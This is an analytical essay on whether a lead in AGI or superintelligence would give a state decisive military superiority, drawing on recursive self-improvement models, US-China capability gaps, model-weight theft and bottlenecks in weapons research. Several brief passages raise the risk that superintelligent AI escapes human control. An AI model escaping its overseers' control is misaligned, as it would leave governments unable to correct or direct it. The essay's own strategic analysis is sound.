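# Whether a Lead in Artificial General Intelligence Would Give a State Decisive Military Superiority

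## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some philosophers, technologists and strategists hold that the first state to build it could soon overpower every other state, including nuclear powers. Others, many of them scholars of war, think that state would gain a real but limited advantage, which its rivals would work to cancel. The argument began among writers on the long-term future of AI and has since reached governments. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Washington to start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that Americans increasingly see themselves in a race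 with China.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Some writers do not distinguish it from AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, uses "AGI" for both human-level and superhuman systems. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), uses the term even more broadly, for everything from today's language models to superintelligence. The definition matters because the boldest predictions concern superintelligence, so they cannot be refuted by showing that human-level AI would leave the military balance roughly intact, or confirmed by pointing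 to the skills of present models.

An AI lead is the time, in months or years, that a rival needs to reach the leader's present AI capability. A six-month lead may be a small gap in capability when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast. A wonder weapon is a new weapon that people expect to decide a conflict by itself. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind.

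### From world domination to strategic monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean technological and other advantages great enough to bring complete world domination. He had in mind a single AI project, not necessarily a state. Brundage's review of the book describes this as one project getting so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism for such a lead in 1965, pointing out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on until it left humans far behind.

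Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on how fast that cycle runs. Katja Grace's online reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He accepted that very fast change could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A large state already has an army and a sizeable share of world output, so it needs a much smaller jump, but its main rivals have armies too.

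In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale doubts that AI would move quickly from human level to far beyond it. AI built by present methods needs lengthy training, so the process would probably take months or years, and several projects might go through it at once with none of them far ahead. Pimpale also uses a stricter definition, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues its own work. Bostrom had treated having the advantage and being willing to use it as separate questions. For a state the two are hard to separate, since a pathogen that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might suit a terrorist group but would give a democracy nothing it could use.

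Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to states. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers inventing weapons day and night, and he expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with what he estimates was a 20- to 30-year technological lead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

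Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If military technology advanced by ten years' worth every year, a lead of two or three years would equal twenty or thirty years of progress at the ordinary pace. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in designs.

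He then extends the claim to nuclear powers. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could infiltrate and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If AI progress were fast enough, he thinks even a lead of months might be enough, for instance if the leader could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking before deploying much else. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or all the frictions that could slow things down, but he argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require "godlike" advances.

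The AI safety researcher Hendrycks and his colleagues, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, are more careful about how much a lead would win. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue adversaries widely while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would also upend the nuclear balance and leave every rival's fate to one state. Next-generation drones, cyberweapons that wreck a country's infrastructure, and devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse could bring subnuclear dominance. A way to find every submarine or mobile launcher, or a missile shield that stops retaliation, could bring the monopoly. In their view, superintelligence is above all a way to speed up all later military innovation, and they suggest that its sole owner might be as overwhelming as the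 Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They present nearly all of this as possibility, and they name candidate superweapons without trying to show that anyone could build them. They do not advise a state to race for the monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that a lead in AGI would give a state decisive military superiority. Proponents expect AI to speed up AI research, which widens its owner's lead over every follower, and to speed up military research, which turns that lead into weapons. They also assume that the owner keeps control of the system. Writers who expect superintelligence to escape human control accept much of this forecast about its power, but expect no state to win.

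### Doubters and planners

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, grants that AGI would bring military advantages but disputes their size. Opponents in war try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on a deception, and the attacking army could have been surrounded if the French and British had seen through it sooner. Weisiger argues that an AGI might find the best available gamble, but it would still be a gamble. He also expects weapons to wear out or be destroyed quickly in a war between strong armies, so the rate of resupply would limit what even a very clever force could do.

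Fearon's central objection is that mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack is extremely hard to escape, but he also objects to the method of argument. If writers can credit AGI with any power the laws of physics permit, they can answer every proposed defence with another imagined threat, and policy discussion cannot get anywhere. This objection applies to Aschenbrenner's "completely new paradigms" and to the "unknown unknowns" that Hendrycks and colleagues include among their superweapons. It applies much less to submarine detection or missile defence, which engineers can assess one at a time.

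Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd, of the American research organisation RAND, neither predict dominance nor dismiss it. They regard AGI as plausible and its consequences as grave enough to plan for. Their paper of February 2025, from which Mitre drew his testimony, lists five problems that AGI could cause:

1. a wonder weapon that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a significant advantage;
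2. a systemic shift in the instruments of national power that alters the global balance;
3. nonexperts who become able to develop weapons of mass destruction;
4. artificial entities with their own agency that threaten global security;
5. strategic instability, as states race and misjudge one another.

The wonder weapon and the systemic shift bear directly on military superiority. A wonder weapon favors whoever develops it first. On the systemic shift, however, Mitre cites the history of military innovation to argue that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than the original breakthrough. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he urges the government to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon, give military operators AI to experiment with, and prepare for contingencies such as a Chinese technological surprise. Fearon considers the same list and judges the wonder weapon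 and the shift in power too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He would put more effort into the danger from nonexperts and, to some extent, instability.

### Battles, conquest and nuclear rivals

This disagreement comes partly from treating three outcomes as one: winning battles, defeating a state that has no nuclear weapons, and disarming or coercing a state that has them.

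To win battles, an army must destroy or drive off the forces in front of it with tolerable losses. Weisiger expects AGI to help armies do this. He thinks the advantage would be largest against armies unprepared for modern war and smaller against an advanced military that lacks only AGI, because its weaker AI would already provide much of the gain in speed.

To defeat a non-nuclear state, the leading state has to turn battlefield victories into territory, a new government or some other settlement. In 1991 the coalition routed Iraq's army, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power. The United States later failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, and Weisiger points out that a lack of military capacity was not the reason.

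Decisive military superiority is the ability to defeat or disarm a major rival without suffering unacceptable damage. Every major rival of the United States today has nuclear weapons, and a nuclear state can lose every battle and still destroy its opponent's cities. The state leading in AGI must therefore either disarm its rival, by destroying or stopping its weapons before they reach their targets, or coerce it, by getting its rulers to give way although they could still retaliate. The Gulf War is good evidence about battles but no evidence about the most important case, a conflict with a nuclear rival.

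### The chain

Several things have to happen between an AI lead and any political result.

1. The state gains an AI lead and keeps it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the key algorithms, or the trained models, from poorly guarded American laboratories.
2. AI speeds up weapons research enough to yield designs that work. Pimpale lists physical experiments and large amounts of power among the things that a wonder weapon may need besides intelligence.
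3. Industry produces the weapons in quantity. Fearon takes the case of a brilliant idea for drone swarms, which becomes real only through factories, production processes and a mass of small decisions.
4. The armed forces adopt them, which means training people, changing organisations and settling many conflicts of preference along the way. The delay between a technology's existence and its effective use by armed forces is the adoption lag.
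5. The weapons have the expected effect on the enemy, under conditions that no test has fully reproduced.
6. The effect outlasts the rival's answer. A countermeasure is a weapon, tactic or change of posture that cancels a rival's advantage, and it need not be as advanced as the thing it cancels.
7. The rival, or the rest of the world, does what the leader wants.

If each of the seven links independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 21 per cent of the time. But success at one link makes success at the next more likely, because a system good enough to design new weapons in months might also be good at running factories and foreseeing countermeasures. Some weapons also depend on fewer links. Aschenbrenner's scenario for a lead of only months relies on hacking, which needs almost no factories and far less adoption than a fleet of drones.

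### The timing rule

Even if every link holds, the leader's advantage lasts only until the rival catches up or finds an answer. Conversion time is the time from having an AI capability to having a usable military force built on it, so it takes in research, production and adoption. Start the clock when the leader reaches the capability. The leader needs *C* years to convert it. The rival trails by *L* years, the AI lead, and then needs *C′* years for its own conversion. A countermeasure arrives at time *A*. The window of superiority is the period between the leader's fielding of the new force and the rival's fielding of its equal or of an answer to it:

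- it opens at *C*;
- it closes at *L* + *C′* or at *A*, whichever is earlier.

If the closing time comes before the opening time, the leader never has a window. Some invented numbers, in years, show how the rule behaves:

| Case | *L* | *C* | *C′* | *A* | Opens | Closes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal conversion | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | none | 5 | 5.5 | 6 months |
| Rival converts faster | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | none | never | – | none; the rival fields first, at 3.5 |
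| Leader converts faster | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | none | 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 years |
| Early countermeasure | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 | 5.25 | 3 months |

If both states take equally long to convert AI into military power, the five years delay the window without shortening it. The common objection that adoption is slow therefore shows only that superiority would come later, unless the rival converts faster or the delay gives it time to find a countermeasure. Without a countermeasure, the window lasts *L* + (*C′* − *C*), so the rival shortens it equally by gaining a year in conversion or a year in AI. The rival may well gain some time in conversion, since it can copy a design the leader has proved and skip the failures.

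Long conversion also helps the rival through *A*. If the leader takes five years to build new factories and run exercises, the rival's intelligence services have five years to work out what is coming, and the rival can start on decoys, jammers or additional warheads well before it has equal AI. A cyber weapon that the leader can prepare in secret within weeks gives no such notice, which is one reason a short AI lead is more dangerous in software than in hardware.

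The rule describes one generation of weapons. If the leader fields a better force every six months and its rival always needs six months to match the last one, the leader stays superior throughout, even though each advantage is short. Aschenbrenner expects something close to this, which requires every step, including manufacturing and training, to move as fast as AI research. With only one generation, six months may be barely enough time to use the advantage. The ground war of 1991 took 100 hours, but the coalition had first spent about half a year moving its forces to the Gulf and bombing Iraq.

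## How large an AI lead could become and how long it would last

The timing rule takes the length of the AI lead, in months, as given. How much a lead of that length matters depends on how fast AI improves, and AI now does part of the research that improves it. In the extreme case, this becomes a runaway cycle, which I. J. Good described in 1965 and called an intelligence explosion.

In this cycle, a model does ordinary research work, writing code, running experiments and finding ways to train its successor with less computation. The same chips can then produce a more capable model, which does a larger share of the next round. Rendall and colleagues describe two further cycles, in which AI improves the design of chips and helps industry make more of them. AI systems can also copy themselves, so the number of researchers can grow along with their ability. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts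 that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey records opinion, but it shows that the idea has support well beyond a few enthusiasts.

### From months to multiples

If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a four-month doubling time, a four-month lead is a twofold gap and a 24-month lead is a 64-fold gap.

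| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 | 4,096 | 17 million |

The leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time does not. Suppose the rival follows the leader's path exactly, seven months behind. Its researchers get the same help from AI when they reach the same point, so the lead stays at seven months, but the gap in capability grows whenever progress speeds up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts this among the dangers of self-improving AI, arguing that a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

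In the most explosive models, capability grows like 1/(*t\** − *t*), where *t\** is the date at which the curve becomes vertical. A rival *L* months behind on the same path then trails by a factor of 1 + *L*/(*t\** − *t*). For a six-month lead, that factor is 1.5 a year before *t\**, 7 a month before and 27 a week before. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to reach infinity. It would level off somewhere, and if both states hit the same ceiling, the rival would catch up *L* months after the leader reached it. If so, a lead is worth most in the middle of the explosion and very little at the end, unless the leader has used it in the meantime.

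None of these factors is a multiple of military power. A common yardstick for AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is roughly the length of computer task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. A model with a 64-hour horizon can do tasks 64 times as long as a model with a one-hour horizon can. Its owner won't necessarily design missiles 64 times faster, and may design them no faster if the engineers are waiting for a test range. Ord compares the horizon to mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. The horizon could go to infinity because a model became perfectly reliable at one kind of task, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

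The apparent size of a lead also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so Ord can describe the same progress in chess programs as linear in rating or exponential in strength. Likewise, a doubling on one measure of AI may be a small fixed step on another. Military usefulness often depends on a threshold, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a particular network. A twofold lead that puts only one side past that threshold may matter more than a 64-fold lead when both sides are already past it.

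### How strong the loop is now

The most direct attempt to measure the loop comes from a group of economists and METR researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. It happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

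- the growth in algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given capability requires) that each unit of growth in research effort brings;
- the extra research effort that each step in AI capability brings;
- the extra capability that each unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency brings.

They set the first at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. Across models, the index rises with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), and the slope of that relationship gives a value of about 6.5. The condition is then 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so *x* must exceed about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. One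 point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, successive models from the American company Anthropic.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas studies early in 2025 had found no clear gain. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out at 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to 15 per cent than the average suggests.

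Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the feedback loop in AI research is strengthening, but does not show that it can sustain itself. When Anthropic compared its models' AI research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April, against 50 per cent for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from companies that sell the models, and the growth in use shows that researchers find AI worth the compute, but not how much faster it makes research.

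Computing power may be the main limit on how fast automated researchers could improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90 per cent on experiments. If research needs that many experiments, a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for the same chips. Good data may also run short, and improvements may become harder to find once the easiest have been made.

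They also expect the loop to speed up narrow abilities before broad ones. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in software and mathematics, and more slowly where answers are harder to check. A leading state could therefore be far ahead in writing code but only slightly ahead in predicting how an enemy commander will react.

### The time each round takes

A further limit is the time each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay in its model, along with the gain from each improvement and the rate at which further improvements get harder. Ord proves that growth can become vertical only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the improvements add up without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an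 example in 1985. If AI researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years, and the faster machines let them double it again in one year, then in six months and so on, the speed would become infinite after four years.

In practice, each loop probably has a minimum duration. Ord estimates that redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, developing a better method of initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. The very short loops improve only a small part of what makes a model good, so their gains soon run out. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up from its human pace to a much faster machine pace, hold that pace for a while and then level off.

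A lead of a given length also contains more rounds of improvement when the generation time is shorter. A six-month lead is one round if each round takes six months, and 26 if each takes a week.

Ord's result makes the 9 per cent estimate less reassuring. Whether growth becomes vertical depends on the whole future course of the loop, so a measurement over a short period can neither confirm nor rule it out. He also points out that a loop far too weak to explode could still matter a great deal. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be equal to five years of ordinary research.

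### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

China is the only close rival to the United States in AI at present, and most measurements put it several months behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145.1 on Epoch's index in November 2025, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, nearly seven months earlier. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so comparing one pair of models gives only a rough estimate of the lag.

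The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. This does not contradict the seven-month lag, because the four-month figure is for a different period and for open versus closed models rather than countries, although many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Both figures are based on general measures, and the lag on hacking alone could be shorter or longer.

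The gap looks much smaller as a percentage of benchmark scores. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's October estimate that the best Chinese models trail by 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. On LiveBench, the test used, the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent in April, a month before Bloomberg Intelligence's 9 per cent, so these figures depend heavily on the choice of test. They also shrink as scores approach the maximum, where the last few points can be the hardest to gain. A gap in months is more useful for judging a military lead.

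In April the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, the state of China's own chip technology and an American crackdown on copying. The evidence is consistent with an American lead of roughly half a year but doesn't clearly show whether it is shrinking.

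All these measurements are backward-looking. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to reach the present American level. The timing rule depends on the forward-looking gap, which can only be forecast because it depends on future chips, talent and how much each side's AI helps its own researchers. Companies also release models only every few weeks or months, so the measured lag can jump when one side launches a model. The comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory that kept its best system for internal research could have a longer lead than they show.

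### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

A rival can shorten a lead by copying. It can learn from published research which methods work, and open-weight models give it a free working system a few months behind the frontier. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, often obtained through that model's public interface. This method, called distillation, doesn't reproduce everything the stronger model can do, but it saves the rival much of the work of discovery.

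Theft of the model weights, the numbers that training produces, would be more drastic, because the thief could run the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies could not at the time stop a determined state from stealing them. On a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding a well-resourced state's most serious operations, most observers placed the companies at level two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months.

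Stealing a model closes the gap once but doesn't change how fast each side progresses. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model, and the leader, with more chips, then progresses three times as fast. After six months the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress at the rival's pace and the rival has made six, so the rival is 12 months behind again. To keep up, it would have to keep stealing models, and it would need enough chips to run them and people able to improve them.

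Computing power is therefore the most plausible source of a lasting lead, though its effect so far has been smaller than the spending suggests. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web, though these figures leave out state funding. Epoch's rough estimates give OpenAI's GPT-5 about 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, GPT-5 should have led by about 18 points on the index, but it led by only 5. Moonshot may have had better algorithms, it may have learned from other companies' models, or the estimates may be wrong.

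This could change once AI does most of the research, because the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips available to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates, which they call out of date, that imply one point on the index is worth 16 to 35 per cent more AI labour. A state 8 points behind could match the leader's research effort by running about three to 11 times as many copies of its weaker model. A state with fewer chips can't do that, and its shortage of copies multiplies the disadvantage of having a weaker model.

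Export controls on chips target this weakness. Bloomberg Intelligence doubts that they work, given China's recent gains, while Ahmed, who forecasts a longer lag, assumes that they are starting to have an effect. Both could be right about different periods, because chips bought before a restriction stay useful for years. A company can also lengthen its lead by keeping its best models and methods secret, which leaves rivals less to copy, but it then loses customer revenue that would help pay for chips.

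### Whether a lead could become decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that very advanced AI could dominate a rival with much weaker AI, but they doubt that any state could get far enough ahead. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, they think it more plausible that dominance would require a lead of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15. Believers in a decisive race seem to assume that at some point a lead of one level is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals can copy, steal or sabotage, and that catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, as Brundage and Werner argue from the diminishing returns to computing power and data.

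People who expect a fast takeoff have a strong reply to the point about levels. If AI research speeds up enough, even a short lead would contain many levels. A six-month lead would cover 15 of them if each took 12 days. Ord's work suggests that this pace would be hard to reach because a model's initial training takes months, although one long training round could also produce a very large jump. The argument about levels can't settle how many would fit into half a year, because a level has no fixed size. The argument is also weakest where power depends on a threshold, as it often does in hacking, because a lead of one level may be enough.

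Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument from diminishing returns is open to a similar reply. They grant that algorithms might keep improving even if extra chips and data bring less and less, and that each new system might find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that in 2026 this cycle was not yet fast enough to sustain itself.

Theft and sabotage are harder for proponents of a fast takeoff to dismiss, because they don't depend on the quality of the rival's research. A government that thought it was months from subjugation would have strong reason to steal the model or, failing that, to attack the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI may improve the leader's defences against hacking. They also doubt that attacks on data centres could stop progress permanently, since better algorithms are not tied to a single site. So these methods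 might delay a decisive lead without preventing it.

Their direct answer to the possibility of an intelligence explosion is that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and an explosion makes losing control more likely. This is a serious objection to racing, but it does not show that the rival would keep up. If the leader lost control of its systems, they could still be far more capable than the rival's, and both governments would have to deal with them. If the leader kept control, the objection would no longer apply, and the rival could narrow the gap only through copying, theft and sabotage.

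## Using AI to speed up weapons research

A state that leads in AI has, in effect, a very large staff of fast researchers, but not yet a new weapon. How soon the researchers can develop one depends on how much of a weapons programme consists of thinking.

### The stages of a programme

A programme usually passes through seven stages, although engineers often overlap and repeat them. It starts with a concept, such as a missile that can turn while flying at many times the speed of sound. Engineers design the missile, simulate it on a computer, build a prototype and fly it at a test range. The flights expose faults, so the engineers redesign the missile, then build and fly it again. When the results are good enough, officials approve it for production.

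Concept, design and redesign are almost entirely mental work. If an AI system can do that work as well as a good engineering team, its owner can run thousands of copies and have them compare thousands of designs. But people still have to build prototypes by casting alloys, machining parts and obtaining components from suppliers, who may make only one a month. Physical tests depend on ranges, instruments, weather and sometimes the duration of the process being studied. For example, chemists can heat samples of rocket propellant to estimate how it will age over ten years, but they have to assume that heating has the same effect as ten years of ageing.

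Simulating a missile takes only computing time, but the results are reliable only where someone has checked the model against experiments. The United States has not set off a nuclear weapon since 1992 and uses simulations, based partly on records of its more than 1,000 past tests, to help judge whether its ageing warheads still work. A weapon that uses a new principle has no such record, so the more inventive the AI's design, the more experiments it is likely to need.

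Human approval can delay a new technology after the research is finished. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a medical example. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government that fears losing a war can waive rules like that. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the complete weapon.

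Weisiger sees a significant risk that a newly fielded military AGI would have blind spots, because present AI solves hard problems but fails at basic reasoning. He expects enemies to look for these blind spots. Testing can't fully reproduce that search because a test range has no real enemy. More thinking beforehand would remove some of the faults, and combat would reveal the rest.

### The bottleneck formula

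Let *f* be the share of a programme's time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes that work. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. Then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law. The example below applies it to a hypothetical ten-year programme in which AI does all the mental work 100 times faster and changes nothing else.

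| Stage | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 6 months | 2 days |
| Design | 2 years | 7 days |
| Simulation | 1 year | 4 days |
| Prototype | 18 months | 18 months |
| Physical tests | 2 years | 2 years |
| Redesign | 18 months | 5 days |
| Approval | 18 months | 18 months |
| Total | 10 years | 5 years and 18 days |

Half the programme is mental work, so *f* is 0.5 and the speed-up is just under 2. If *f* were 0.9, the same AI would cut the programme to about 1.1 years, and if it were 0.99, to about ten weeks. These numbers are illustrative, and *f* would differ from one weapon to another. Whatever the values, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes. In the programme above, replacing an AI that works 100 times faster with one that works a million times faster would save 18 days.

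Covid vaccines show how small the mental share can be in a rushed programme. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Manufacturing and clinical trials took nearly all of the time in between. (Years of earlier research on related viruses had made the quick design possible, and AI might have shortened those.)

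The formula also helps show what an AI lead is worth. Suppose the leader is six months ahead in AI and both states run identical programmes, one after another. If each programme takes five years, the leader has the newer weapon for six months in every five years. If each takes 1.1 years, the leader has it nearly half the time. If each takes ten weeks, the leader is always two or three generations ahead. Producing and adopting each weapon would lengthen the intervals, so these are upper estimates of the leader's advantage.

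A state can change *f*, though. Suppose a programme's five years of physical work consist of five one-year rounds of building and flying. If better simulation lets the engineers succeed after two rounds, they save three years without making any single test faster. They can also fly several variants at once if the state pays for more prototypes and ranges. A state in a hurry can also pick projects that mostly require thinking, such as software.

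### The Manhattan Project

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in August 1942. Its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, three years after the project began.

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion. According to the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Los Alamos accounted for about $74 million, or 4 per cent. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, most of which enriched uranium, cost about $1.19 billion, and the Hanford site in Washington state, which made plutonium, cost about $390 million. Together, Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for 84 per cent of the total.

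If a superhuman designer had given the Army perfect drawings of an atomic bomb in August 1942, the Army would still have lacked the plutonium or enriched uranium to build it. Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium the following February. Oak Ridge did not produce enough enriched uranium for the uranium bomb until July 1945, months after the design was ready. The Soviet Union also needed plants to make these materials, which is part of the reason the American nuclear monopoly lasted until 1949 even though Soviet spies had obtained the plutonium bomb's design.

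The formula needs shares of time, however, and the accounts only give shares of money, so they don't establish that *f* = 0.04. Much of the money was also spent because the scientists didn't know which method of enriching uranium would work, so the project built plants for several at once. A sufficiently good physicist or engineer might have told them which to skip. Other facts could only be learned by experiment. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured the first plutonium made in a reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples made earlier in a cyclotron. This ruled out the simple gun design for plutonium, and the laboratory spent the next year on a much harder one. Chemists had suspected that reactor plutonium might cause trouble, but nobody could measure how much until a reactor had made some.

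### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most careful case that AI would speed up technology enormously. The human research workforce grows by at most 4 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total research effort of AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year in 2025. Once AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, the combined total starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

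More effort does not bring progress in proportion, for two reasons. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another, so that 100 times as many do only about 30 times as much. And people find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant. They put both effects into a standard model from growth economics:

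growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

In a model where technological progress depends on research effort and the level of technology already reached, making a century's progress in ten years requires research effort to rise about 600-fold. A conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not set off a runaway cycle of improving its own software. AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model.

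Research also needs laboratories and experiments, so they split *S* into cognitive work *C* and physical work and equipment *P*, and replace it with *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of American spending on research and development. If *P* stays fixed, *C* must rise about 80-fold to make progress ten times faster at the outset, compared with about 22-fold if research depended on cognitive work alone. They add a further margin and assume that a century of progress in a decade would take a 10,000-fold rise in cognitive work, which is a thousandth of the rise in their conservative scenario.

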